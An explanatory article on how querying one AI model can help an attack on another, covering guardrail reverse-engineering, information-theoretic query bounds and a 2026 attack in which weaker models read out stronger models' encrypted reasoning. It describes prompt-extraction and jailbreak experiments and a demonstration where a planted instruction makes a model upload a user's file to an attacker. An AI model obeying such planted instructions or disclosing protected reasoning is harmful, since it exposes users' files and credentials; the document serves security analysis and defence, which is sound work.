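# Black-box access and information leakage across models: how querying one model can help an attack on another

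## Black-box access when the attacker can also query a second model

Black-box access to an AI model is the ability to send it inputs and read its outputs without seeing its code or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Customers of commercial chatbots usually have only this kind of access. Companies count it as a protection because an attacker who can't look inside a model has to learn about it through queries, which the company can limit. But an attacker can also query other models, and what they learn from one can help them attack another.

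Suppose two chatbots run the same filter, a separate program that checks each message and blocks the ones it classifies as harmful. The first chatbot allows each customer 100 messages a day, and the second has no limit. If it takes 20,000 messages to work out which messages the filter blocks, the work would take 200 days on the first chatbot. An attacker who uses the second can finish far sooner, and then needs to send the first only a few messages already known to pass the filter. The first chatbot's limit still has some value, because the chatbot may refuse messages that pass the filter, and the attacker can only find that out by querying it. But the limit protects the filter no better than the loosest limit on any chatbot that runs the same filter. Working out a filter's behavior this way is plausible, since *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes how an attacker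 with black-box access can train an imitation of a chatbot's filter from the chatbot's replies.

### Access, oracles and the two models

The target model is the model the attacker wants to defeat or learn a secret from. A source model is any other model the attacker can query or run to learn about the target. In formulas, the source is A and the target is B. A filter like the one above is a guardrail. A system's defence configuration is its choice of protections and their settings (filters, rules, thresholds, input processing). A surrogate is a local model that the attacker builds or picks to imitate the target or its defence.

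White-box access is full knowledge of a model's weights, code and defences, though researchers have not always defined it that way. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of machine-learning security, also applied the term to attackers who had only some information about the model or its training data. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reserved it for complete knowledge. The US standards institute's current taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) does the same, and classes partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights, as "gray-box".

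All of these definitions describe what an attacker knows about one model. With two models, an attacker can have black-box access to the target and white-box access to the source, for instance because the source's developer has published its weights. "Black-box" then describes the attacker's access to the target but doesn't limit what the attacker knows about it, since some of that knowledge can come from elsewhere.

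Machine-learning researchers and cryptographers both use the word "oracle" for a system that answers an attacker's chosen questions and so gives away information it should protect. Papernot and colleagues explained why querying an oracle works against learned models. Pairs of inputs and outputs carry a good deal of information about the model that produced them, and an attacker needs relatively little of it because attacks on one model often succeed on another.

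### What a reply contains

The simplest reply is a label, such as "allowed" or "blocked". A score also gives the model's confidence in each possible label. A chatbot returns text, which contains much more information. A refusal works like a label, and its wording can also show whether the guardrail or the model itself rejected the message. Response time can reveal information too. An immediate refusal may come from a filter that stopped the message before the model ran. Cryptographers have broken web encryption by measuring how long a server takes to check a message.

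The difficulty of an attack depends on whether the model returns scores or only labels. With scores, as NIST explains, an attacker can estimate which small change to an input moves the model's output most, without seeing the weights. With only labels, the attacker has to trace the boundary where one label changes to another. This is harder but still workable, since recent methods for fooling classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

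Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, put the comparison on a formal footing. Their "information extraction oracle" takes a query, returns information and keeps a state. For query access the state is *k*, the number of queries the attacker has left. One oracle dominates another if an efficient computation can turn each of its replies into the other's reply to the same query. An oracle that returns scores dominates one that returns labels, because anyone can read the label off the largest score, while nobody can recover the scores from the label. An oracle that hands over the weights dominates both. Where neither of two oracles dominates the other, the attacker who holds both has a combined oracle that returns the pair of replies:

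O_A&B(x) = [O_A(x), O_B(x)]

Fenaux and Kerschbaum wrote this for different kinds of information about a single classifier, but it also applies to a source and a target, and it distinguishes two ways a source can help. The source may return something the attacker could not compute from the target's replies, such as scores where the target gives labels. Or it may return exactly what the target returns but allow more queries, as with the two chatbots that share a filter. Their filters give identical verdicts, so each oracle dominates the other, and pairing them increases *k* without adding a new kind of information. An attacker's query budget therefore has to cover queries to every model they use. If the source has no query limit, limiting queries to the target cannot bound what the attacker learns about the filter.

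A defender might want to keep keys, settings and hidden reasoning out of a model's replies. Keys, the familiar case, are short random values that encrypt data or seed a random process. Settings include the threshold at which a guardrail blocks a message. Hidden reasoning, a newer case, is the working text that many models produce before they answer. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) write in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that companies hide this text because competitors could train their own models on it (distillation) and because it can contain private or harmful material that the final answer leaves out.

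### Three routes from one model to another

The simplest route is a secret or defence that both models share, such as a key, a random seed or a guardrail. While both models use the same one, whatever the attacker learns about it from the source applies exactly to the target, without further work. If one company moves its threshold or updates its filter, the attacker's knowledge becomes less reliable.

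Two models can also have related weaknesses without sharing a secret. If developers trained them on similar data or built both from the same earlier model, an input that defeats one is more likely than usual to defeat the other. An attack developed on one model is said to transfer if it succeeds on another. In the usual procedure, as NIST describes it, the attacker trains a surrogate model, develops the attack on it with white-box access, and then tries the attack on the target. Some methods query the target to train the surrogate. Others use a group of substitute models and do not query the target until the attack is ready, so a query limit on the target does not hinder the preparation. Transfer is not guaranteed, and the attacker may have to try several inputs before one works. How much this handicaps the attacker is debatable. Fenaux and Kerschbaum concluded from their survey that attackers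 who lack information about the target can make up for much of that lack with information about its training data or training process, and can end up with attacks almost as strong.

In the remaining route, the source is authorized to decrypt the target's data. The attacker doesn't learn a key or need a weakness that both systems share. They give the target's encrypted data to the source and get it to disclose the contents, as Panfilov and colleagues did when they had weaker models read out the encrypted reasoning of stronger ones.

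The remedy depends on the route by which access to one model helps an attack on the other. Giving each model its own key removes the shared secret, but it doesn't prevent attacks that exploit mistakes both models learned. Even if a model resists every known attack, its data can still leak through a related model that has permission to read it. Some cases involve two routes, usually because the source model's authority comes from a shared key.

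### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long accepted that the security of a cryptosystem must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives this as the modern form of a rule that August Kerckhoffs published in an 1883 article on military ciphers. His version, the second of six rules, was that the system must not require secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble.

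Many people build, sell and use a cipher machine, and any of them may lose or betray it. A new design takes years, but a key is small, few people hold it, and they can change it overnight. Kerckhoffs's third rule was that keys should be easy to change. Petitcolas draws a general security lesson from the two rules together, which is that a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace, because each one is a place where the system can break.

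A company still does not have to publish its filter. Keeping the rules secret forces an attacker to spend time working them out, and that delay may be useful. The principle only forbids a design that fails once the rules are known. By that standard, the limited chatbot was vulnerable from the start, because anyone could already query a working copy of its filter.

Carlini and colleagues applied the principle to machine learning. They argued that a defender cannot reasonably expect the workings of a defence to stay secret, even from attackers with black-box access, and that evaluators should therefore assume the attacker has full knowledge. The analogy with cryptography is imperfect because a trained guardrail, unlike a cipher, does not separate neatly into a public method and a secret key. Its weights are both the design of the defence and what its owner wants to hide. NIST also notes that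 the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that many defences are in use because they appear to work.

### Two conditions for a secret

Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret, on at least two conditions. The secret must be easy to replace, so that the defender can efficiently generate a new one if it leaks. It must also be nonextractable, meaning that an attacker who can query the system cannot learn anything about it.

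A key is easy to replace, but a guardrail's learned boundary is hard to replace because its owner has to retrain the guardrail or buy another, and the new one may block much the same messages. Hidden reasoning can't be replaced at all. Once someone has read it, generating new reasoning doesn't make the old reasoning private again, so it has to be protected by a key or by controlling who may open it.

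Carlini and colleagues gave two examples to illustrate nonextractability. A defence that draws fresh random numbers for every query is nonextractable if the attacker can know the distribution of the numbers but not the values drawn. A defence that adds one fixed random vector to the model's output is extractable, because the attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

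The failing example also shows that what an attacker learns depends on which system it can query. Suppose the expected scores for some input are (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) and the secret vector is (0.3, −0.2, 0.1). Adding the vector changes the model's scores to (2.3, 0.8, 0.6). If the target returns only labels, the attacker sees the first label win, as it would have without the vector, and learns almost nothing. If a second service uses the same vector and returns scores, the attacker can query it once and subtract the expected scores to recover the whole vector, even though the target's replies reveal no more than before.

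*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) attacked TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. The attacker recorded encrypted connections to an up-to-date server that leaked nothing useful when probed. But the server's operator might have installed the same private key on another machine, often a mail server, that still accepted SSLv2, an insecure protocol from the 1990s. The attacker sent altered pieces of the recorded traffic to this older machine, whose responses depended on whether each piece decrypted to a correctly formed message. With enough responses, the attacker could decrypt one of the recorded connections in under eight hours, using $440 of rented computing.

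Until then, leaving SSLv2 enabled had not seemed to matter, because up-to-date browsers never used it. Aviram and colleagues found that about 17% of the web servers they scanned still accepted SSLv2, but 33% were vulnerable. They attributed the difference to widespread reuse of keys and certificates. Roughly half of the vulnerable servers would therefore have passed an inspection that only checked whether the server itself accepted SSLv2. These figures describe web servers in 2016 and don't estimate the risk for AI models, but inspecting each model separately would be the same mistake.

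The attacker in DROWN never obtained the private key, but Carlini and colleagues' condition rules out leaking *any* information about the secret. Each response from the old server disclosed a little about what the key did to a message the attacker had chosen. Because the new server used the same key, the attacker could use the old server as an oracle to decrypt the new server's traffic.

They describe an attacker who queries "the system", in the singular. If the attacker can also query a second model, the condition has to cover every system that the attacker can query and whose replies depend on the secret, with all the replies taken together. The target's owner may be unable to check that. A company that buys its guardrail from a supplier can test its own chatbot thoroughly and still not know who else runs the same guardrail, what query limit they set, or whether their product displays the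 scores that its own chatbot hides.

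## How much one model's replies can reveal about another model's secret

The owner of a target model usually can't inspect every other model that an attacker might query. Information theory partly makes up for this by giving an upper limit on how much another model's replies can reveal about the target's secret, and a lower limit on how many queries an attacker needs. Both limits hold however skilled the attacker is.

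### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty that a single yes/no answer settles when both answers are equally likely. A secret with 1,024 equally likely values has 10 bits of entropy, because ten answers that each halve the candidates are just enough to identify it. If some values are likelier than others, the entropy is lower. For a secret S that takes the value s with probability p(s), the entropy is

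H(S) = Σ p(s) · log2(1/p(s))

With K equally likely values this comes to log2 K.

Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty the replies remove on average. If R is everything the attacker sees, then

I(R; S) = H(S) − H(S | R)

where H(S | R) is the average entropy that remains after the attacker has seen R. The result is zero if the replies have nothing to do with the secret, and H(S) if they determine it completely.

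Mutual information is an average, so it can make a dangerous system look safe. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, repeats the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith's example of a system that leaks its whole secret one time in eight. If the secret is a 128-bit key and the system otherwise leaks nothing, the mutual information is only 16 bits. A system that always leaks the same 16 bits of the key has the same mutual information, but its attacker has almost no chance of guessing the other 112. Smith's alternative, min-entropy leakage, measures how much the replies raise the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try.

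### From the source's secret to the target's

Write S_A for the source's secret, S_B for the target's, and R_A for the source's replies. Suppose the attacker queries only the source, and the replies depend on the target's secret only through the source's own. The three then form a chain:

S_B → S_A → R_A

The data-processing inequality is a theorem about such chains. Processing a signal cannot add information about where the signal came from, so no link can carry more than the link before it passed on. Here it gives

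I(R_A; S_B) ≤ min{ I(R_A; S_A), I(S_A; S_B) }

The attacker can't learn more about the target's secret than they learn about the source's, or more than the two secrets have in common. This limit also holds when the attacker chooses each query after reading the earlier replies. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) covers that case by counting the queries as part of what the attacker sees.

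If the two secrets are identical, every bit the attacker learns about one is also a bit about the other. If they are independent, I(S_A; S_B) is zero and querying the source does not help. Secrets can also partly overlap. Suppose each is a string of ten random binary digits and the two strings share only their first six. An attacker who learns the source's whole string then learns only 6 bits about the target's, and one who learns just the source's last four digits learns nothing about the target's.

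Researchers who study information leakage studied this problem before anyone applied it to AI models. *Abstract Hidden Markov Models* (2017) gives the example of a database of Lithuanian heights that doesn't include Alan Turing. Someone who already knows how Turing's height relates to the database can work out his height by querying it, even though the database's program never mentions him. Bordenabe and Smith (2016), in *Correlated secrets in quantitative information flow*, call this Dalenius leakage. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) treats it as two channels in series, one from the outside secret to the system's own secret and one from the system's secret to the replies.

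Mestel gives a limit that a source's owner can calculate without knowing who shares its secret. The min-entropy leakage about another secret cannot exceed the capacity of the source's own replies, whatever that secret is and however it relates to the source's. If the source answers six yes/no questions, there are at most 64 possible sequences of answers, so the answers can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing any related secret by at most 64.

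None of this covers a source that can open the target's data. Such a source's replies depend directly on the target's hidden reasoning, so they can disclose it even if the two models have no secret in common. The chain also no longer holds if the attacker's queries contain material taken from the target, as they did in DROWN.

Information theory also ignores computing time. A public encryption key determines its private key, so the mutual information between them is as large as it can be, yet nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from the public one. The limit that the inequality sets on leakage may therefore be far higher than what any real attacker could extract. A limit of zero is still reliable, because no amount of computing recovers information that the replies don't contain.

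### The minimum number of queries

Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, turns bits into a number of queries. Suppose the attacker has to identify one of K equally likely secrets and can accept a probability ε of being wrong. Once they have made a guess, there is at most 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is right. If it is wrong, there is also uncertainty about which other value is correct. That is at most log2 K bits, and it arises only a fraction ε of the time. At most 1 + ε·log2 K bits can therefore remain. The attacker started with log2 K, so the replies must have supplied the difference. If no reply carries more than C bits, the number of queries n must satisfy

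n ≥ ((1 − ε) · log2 K − 1) / C

With K = 1,024 and ε = 0.05, the attacker needs 8.5 bits. That takes at least 9 queries at 1 bit per reply, or 850 at 0.01 bit.

These figures are slightly too low because the derivation rounds in the attacker's favour. Nine yes/no answers can distinguish only 512 values, so an attacker with nine answers is right at most half the time and needs a tenth. Without the rounding, Fano's inequality gives 10 queries at 1 bit per reply and 922 at 0.01 bit. An attacker can get close to the minimum if the model answers reliably. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) reports extracting an n-bit secret from a simulated corporate assistant with about n yes/no questions and a success probability above 99%.

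Now suppose the target shares 6 of its 10 bits with a source, and the attacker has learned the source's secret completely. That leaves 16 candidates for the target's secret, and the attacker has to get the last 4 bits from the target because further queries to the source can't help. With K = 16, the formula gives a minimum of 3 queries for 95% success if each reply leaks 1 bit, or 280 if each leaks 0.01 bit. At 0.01 bit per reply, a limit of 500 queries to the target would rule out 95% success against the full secret, but not against the remaining 4 bits.

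The value of C must hold for every reply, including those late in the attack. Asking whether the secret is one particular value out of 1,024 yields about 0.01 bit, because the answer is almost certainly no. When only two candidates remain, asking about one of them yields a full bit. Scarlett and Cevher warn about this for adaptive queries, because a secret that is uniformly distributed at the start may no longer be uniform after a few replies. An evaluator who measures the information in early replies and treats it as the maximum for any reply will overestimate how many queries an attack needs.

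The minimum number of queries also depends on ε. For the key that leaks one time in eight, the formula with C = 16 and ε = 0.05 gives a minimum of 8 queries. That is correct for an attacker who wants 95% success, but an attacker who accepts a one-in-eight chance needs only one query.

### Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to language models and counted how many queries real attacks took. They attacked GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They tried to extract the system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts), jailbreak the model (get it to produce harmful material it should refuse to write), and recover articles that they had made the model unlearn.

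The researchers varied how much the attacker could see. The attacker always saw the model's answer, and in some runs also saw its written reasoning, its scores for each piece of text, or both. Two adaptive attack methods used each reply to improve the next query. A non-adaptive method rephrased the request until it worked. The researchers capped all attacks at 2,000 queries.

Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw the scores, and a few dozen when they saw the full reasoning. For the adaptive attacks, the number of queries was roughly inversely proportional to the estimated information in each reply. An exact inverse relation has a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, and the average slopes for the seven models ran from −0.97 to −1.03. For the non-adaptive attack they ran from −0.32 to 0.26, presumably because its rephrasing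 makes no use of what the replies reveal.

Kaneko and Baldwin write that none of the adaptive slopes differed significantly from −1. Their table has one exception, a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1, though one value that low is unsurprising among so many regressions. The relation also held when they made the models' output less random, which reduced leakage and made the attacks take longer.

Kaneko and Baldwin trained a small network to estimate how much each reply revealed about a yes/no label: whether the attack had succeeded. They used the same label when the secret was a whole system prompt or article, so the experiments don't show how many bits of the hidden text each reply gave away. Their estimators give lower bounds, so the true leakage may be higher.

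In the experiments, each model was attacked separately, so the results don't test the inequality between a source and a target. But they suggest how much the choice of source could matter. If two models shared a secret and only one displayed its reasoning, an attacker would have good reason to query that one, and hiding the other's reasoning would do little to protect the secret.

### An error in the theoretical minimum

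Kaneko and Baldwin's Theorem 1, a different lower bound from the one above, can't be right. It states that, for any kind of secret, an attacker needs at least log2(1/ε)/I queries to reduce the error to ε, where I is the most information that one reply can carry. If the secret is either yes or no with equal odds, and the model always answers truthfully, one reply carries 1 bit and reveals the secret with no error. But for ε = 0.01, the theorem requires at least 7 queries.

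The proof goes wrong near the end. Fano's inequality gives the minimum information the replies must supply, which is the secret's entropy minus the remaining uncertainty. Kaneko and Baldwin say this uncertainty is at most log2(1/ε). That is correct for a yes/no secret when ε is at most one half, but it can fail for a secret with many possible values. In the next line, they use log2(1/ε) as the minimum information the replies must supply, which doesn't follow even for a yes/no secret.

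Fano's inequality can't produce this result for a yes/no secret by any other route either. The secret holds only 1 bit, so an attacker never needs more than 1 bit to learn it, however small ε is. Scarlett and Cevher note that the rounded formula is useless here because it gives a negative number, and they use the unrounded version:

I(R; S) ≥ 1 − H2(ε)

H2(ε) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability ε. For ε = 0.01, the attacker needs 0.92 bits. At 0.01 bit per reply, that takes at least 92 queries, whereas Theorem 1 gives 665.

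The number of replies an attacker needs grows with log(1/ε) because the replies are noisy. Suppose each reply to the yes/no question is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. The attacker asks repeatedly, and each "yes" triples the odds in favour of yes, while each "no" divides them by three. To be wrong only a fraction ε of the time, the attacker needs odds of roughly 1/ε to 1. Since the odds grow by multiplication, the number of replies needed to reach that level grows with the logarithm of 1/ε.

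The right measure of progress here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average evidence that one reply provides for the true answer against the false one. If p(r) is the probability of reply r when the secret is yes, and q(r) its probability when the secret is no, the divergence is

D = Σ p(r) · log2(p(r)/q(r))

and the attacker needs about log2(1/ε)/D replies on average. The method that achieves this is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s, which adds up the evidence after every reply and stops once there is enough. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, compare it with a test that fixes the number of samples in advance. For two normal distributions whose means and variance are known, Wald's test needs about a quarter as many samples on average when the permitted error is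 small. Reducing replies to single bits doesn't remove the logarithm. *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback* (2026) proves that the total divergence needed to find the best of several noisy options still grows at least in proportion to log(1/δ), where δ is the permitted error.

Kaneko and Baldwin cite Wald's test for their Theorem 2, which concerns how quickly an attacker can succeed, but they treat divergence (D) and mutual information (I) as nearly the same quantity. In the main text they put the two within a factor of two of each other, and in the appendix they use "mutual information" for an expected log-likelihood ratio, which is a divergence. For a yes/no secret with equal odds, D is always at least twice I and can be any number of times larger. If replies are right 75% of the time, I is 0.19 bits and D is 0.79 bits.

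The confusion makes attacks seem to need more queries than they do. In the 75% example with ε = 0.01, Theorem 1 gives a minimum of 36 queries. But an attacker who asks 19 times and takes the majority answer is wrong 0.9% of the time. One who stops as soon as either answer leads by five needs about ten queries on average and is wrong 0.4% of the time. A company that trusted the theorem and allowed 30 queries would have allowed more than the attacker needs.

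### What survives

Kaneko and Baldwin also derive the bound for K equally likely secrets from Fano's inequality, which is valid if C is a true maximum. They then simplify the bound to log2(1/ε)/I, which is valid only when (1 − ε)·log2 K − 1 is at least log2(1/ε). With 1,024 possible secrets, this condition fails once ε drops below about 1 in 500. Even when the simplified bound holds, it is never stronger than the Fano bound, so an evaluator has no reason to use it.

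Theorem 2 still holds for noisy yes/no secrets as a statement about what an attacker can achieve. Because D is larger than I, Wald's test needs no more than about log2(1/ε)/I queries on average, and usually far fewer. The measured inverse relation between leakage and queries also still holds, but it doesn't support Theorem 1 in particular, because any formula with I in the denominator, including Fano's, predicts a slope of −1. The slope also doesn't show how the number of queries depends on ε.

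For large secrets and noisy replies, both effects matter. Naghshvar and Javidi (2012), in *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, build on a result by Marat Burnashev about sending one of K messages over a noisy channel when the sender can see what arrives. The expected number of uses of the channel is roughly

log2 K / C + log2(1/ε) / D

The first term is the number of queries needed to find the right candidate, and the second is the number needed to confirm it. With 1,024 candidates, replies that are right 75% of the time and ε = 0.01, an attacker would need about 53 queries to find the secret and 8 to confirm it. The attacker may need more, because Burnashev's sender knows the message and can choose signals to suit it, while an attacker has to choose queries without knowing the secret. If the replies contain no errors, D is infinite and the second term is zero, which is why one truthful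 answer was enough for the yes/no secret.

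## How a weaker model was made to read out a stronger model's encrypted reasoning

The calculations above assume that each reply reveals a little of the secret. But in 2026 researchers recovered almost all of commercial models' hidden reasoning in as few as two requests. They took the encrypted reasoning of a stronger model (the target) and passed it to a weaker model from the same company (the source), which could read it.

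### Why customers hold reasoning they can't read

When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, it hid their reasoning. According to PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'*, OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning.

OpenAI has since tried to measure what a competitor would gain from the hidden text. It trained two copies of one student model on a stronger model's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw what a customer sees, including summaries of the reasoning. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing that OpenAI tested, and the other copy did better with less.

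A model keeps nothing between requests, so with each new message a customer's program resends the whole conversation through an API (an interface for software). Hiding the reasoning from customers would leave it out of that conversation, and the model would have to continue a long task without it. A provider could store the reasoning itself, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google instead encrypted it and sent it to the customer, whose software returns it with the next request. Panfilov and colleagues explain this as a way to avoid the cost of storage.

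### What authenticated encryption guarantees

The encrypted reasoning block uses a standard method called authenticated encryption with associated data. It contains the encrypted reasoning, a number the server uses only once so that identical texts look different after encryption, and an authentication tag, which is a short checksum that only a holder of the key can compute. A header may also identify the model, the type of block and the key.

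When the block comes back, the server recomputes the tag. If anyone has altered the block, the two tags differ and the server can reject it. If the tags match, the server decrypts the reasoning and puts it into the model's input as ordinary text. As long as the key stays secret, outsiders can't read a block or forge one.

But an exact copy of a block has a valid tag no matter who sends it or in which conversation. To prevent reuse, the server has to bind the block to its context. For example, it can include the customer's account number in the associated data, which the tag covers but the encryption doesn't hide. When a block returns, the server computes the tag with the sender's account number, so a block from another account fails the check.

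No provider had publicly described its scheme in detail by July 2026, so outsiders had to infer the design from how the APIs behaved. Panfilov and colleagues concluded that each provider appeared to protect all its blocks with a single global key.

Encryption also can't protect the reasoning once the server has decrypted it for a model. After that, only the model's training and the filters around it keep the model from repeating the text to the customer. If a server will decrypt a block for any of six models, the reasoning is about as safe as it would be with the most easily manipulated one.

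### Reuse across sessions, users and models

Panfilov and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a server can be too permissive about where a block comes from.

It may accept a block from a different session or from a different point in the same one. This lets customers shorten or edit a long conversation without losing the model's reasoning, but it also lets an attacker put genuine reasoning into a fabricated conversation.

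The provider may accept an encrypted reasoning block that another user received, so anyone who finds a stranger's block can try to have it read out. An attacker can also plant a block in a session that someone else will resume. The attacker can't forge a block, but they can get a model to produce reasoning that contains an instruction, and the provider then encrypts and authenticates that reasoning as usual. In the researchers' demonstration, the victim resumed a shared session and asked for a script to edit a presentation. The model treated the planted instruction, which didn't appear in the visible conversation, as its own earlier reasoning and wrote a script that also uploaded the file to the attacker's server.

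Finally, the server may accept a block that a different model produced. This lets a customer switch to a cheaper model partway through a task, and it's what allowed the researchers to use a weaker model as a decryption oracle. They tested six models from each provider in July 2026:

| Provider | Whose blocks the models could use | Weaker model used for extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every Claude model could use every other's, except that only Claude Fable 5 could use Fable 5's | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
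| OpenAI | The three GPT-5.6 models could use one another's and those of older models; older models could use only their own | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Google | Every Gemini model could use every other's | Gemini Robotics 1.6 |

A positive result in these tests meant only that the second model responded to the reasoning in the block, not that it copied the reasoning out in full.

Fable 5 could use the reasoning of the five other Claude models, but they couldn't use Fable 5's, so an attacker who wanted its reasoning would have had to get it from Fable 5 itself. Anthropic evidently had a way to confine one model's blocks without restricting the others. This exception, like the limits on the older GPT models, is also hard to reconcile with a single key that opens every block. Either the provider used more than one key, or its server checked which model had produced a block, or it discarded other models'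 blocks before the model saw them. The tests don't show which of these explanations is correct.

### How faithful the extracted text was

In the extraction experiments, the researchers asked a strong model an ordinary question and kept the encrypted block that came with the answer. They then put that block into a request to the weaker model, as though it held the weaker model's own reasoning, and got the weaker model to write the reasoning out.

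The difficulty depended on the weaker model. With Haiku 4.5, one fixed request worked throughout the main test. GPT-5.6 Luna was more capable and better defended, so the researchers had to vary their requests, try repeatedly and work around safeguards against distillation. OpenAI's restrictions on its older models may therefore have made extraction harder, because the researchers could not use those models to read out the reasoning.

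Only the providers can see the true reasoning, so the researchers compared its length with that of the extracted text. Providers charge for hidden reasoning by the token, a short piece of text, so the API reports how many tokens the strong model produced. The researchers gave each of 17 models 120 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and extracted the reasoning. They then sent the extracted text back to the same model as ordinary input to see how many tokens the API counted.

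For all three providers, the median ratio of extracted to reported tokens was 1.00. Between 82% and 89% of the extracted texts were within 5% of the reported length, according to the summary that Panfilov and colleagues published with Snyk, a security company involved in the work. The extracted text was about five times as long as the reasoning summary that a customer normally sees.

Matching lengths make it unlikely that the weaker models were summarizing or freely inventing text. A model could still get a number or a variable name wrong without changing the length much. The runs also had a limit of 12,000 tokens, so they don't show how well a weaker model copies much longer reasoning.

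Some of the extracted reasoning contained dangerous details that the strong model had worked out but omitted from its visible answer, which was a safe refusal. Providers often check only the visible answer for harmful content.

### Passwords in public logs

Programmers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, programs in which a model edits files and runs commands by itself. If the software saved the encrypted reasoning blocks, the logs contain those too. Until the providers changed their systems, a stranger could have gotten these blocks decrypted.

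Panfilov and colleagues collected 315,320 blocks of encrypted reasoning from 6,708 public sessions and had weaker models read them. The researchers found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials. Of these, 62 API keys (passwords that let a program use a paid service), 33 other passwords and 30 personal email addresses came from genuine user sessions.

That comes to roughly one leaked item per 570 blocks. The rate describes only this sample, since people who publish their logs may be more or less careful than average about what's in them. The researchers think teams whose agents work on live systems are at much higher risk than the people in the sample.

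The people who published these logs couldn't have checked the blocks because they couldn't read them. Some had removed sensitive details from the visible text. In other cases, the user had never typed the information, and the model had retrieved it from its stored memory of earlier conversations. Careful behaviour can itself cause a leak. In an illustration from the Snyk summary, before publishing some code, an agent lists in its reasoning every key it needs to remove.

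The leaked items offer a second check on the extraction. The Snyk summary counts 704 items in genuine user sessions, of which 64 appear nowhere in the visible log, so the other 640 must appear both there and in the extracted reasoning. A weaker model that received only the encrypted block could hardly have invented 640 strings that match a log it had never seen. The 64 are less certain because the log has nothing to compare them with. This argument depends on the figure of 704, which doesn't fit the other counts of 367 and 182, since those add up to only 549 for all sessions. The larger number may include repeats, but the summary doesn't explain the difference.

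Anyone who has published such a log should assume that its reasoning is public and replace any credentials the agent handled. The researchers advise removing the encrypted blocks before sharing future logs, because editing the visible text leaves the blocks unchanged.

### Why monitoring the stronger model can miss the attack

In this attack, the requests to the stronger model look normal because the attacker just asks a programming question and gets an answer. The suspicious request goes to a cheaper model, perhaps weeks later and from another account, so a provider could miss it by monitoring only the model whose reasoning is being extracted.

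If the blocks come from public logs, the attacker never contacts the stronger model, so its query limits and training to refuse don't hinder the attack. Someone else has already paid for the reasoning, and the researchers describe the cost of decoding 10,000 blocks with Haiku 4.5 as negligible.

The provider runs both models, though, and can look at their traffic together. If a block's header names the model that produced it, the server can detect when the block is sent to a different model. Customers who switch models for ordinary reasons cause the same mismatch, so the provider needs further signs of an attack, such as the same unusual request coming from many accounts.

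### From the first warning to the July campaign

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reported in May 2026 that customers could replay reasoning blocks out of order and in other sessions. Providers at first acknowledged no security implications, according to Panfilov and colleagues. The newsletter weijinresearch reports second-hand that Green told OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both thought the risk unlikely to materialize. They may have reasoned that replaying a block doesn't reveal its contents. An attacker still has to get a model to write out the contents, and Panfilov and colleagues later showed that a weaker model would do this easily.

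The researchers ran their tests in early July and reported the results to the providers before publishing on 10 August. All three providers acknowledged the report. The same attacks no longer worked when the researchers tried them again, so the compatibility results describe the APIs as they were in early July, not the current ones.

By then others were trying something similar. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort to extract its models' reasoning that began in the first week of July. Activity was low until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users. Users averaged at most four requests each, so a limit on each account would have blocked few of them. OpenAI then traced related requests to a group of more than 15,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to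 copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the activity by 28 July.

In one method, the operators moved encrypted reasoning into a different conversation and told the model there to write it out as readable text. OpenAI said the operators "did not break our encryption" or gain direct access to stored conversations. This is consistent with the researchers' finding that the server decrypted the blocks as designed.

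OpenAI's account counts attempts that were "not necessarily successful", as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out, and gives neither a success rate nor the names of the models involved. It therefore shows that people tried to reuse blocks across conversations, but not that they used a weaker model to read a stronger model's blocks. OpenAI separately confirmed the cross-model weakness that outside researchers had reported, along with another in the way its systems condense long conversations.

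#### Who was behind it

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. OpenAI said it didn't know whether everyone involved was working for the same actor, and didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI's post gave no technical evidence for the attribution, and the company declined to give more detail "for security reasons".

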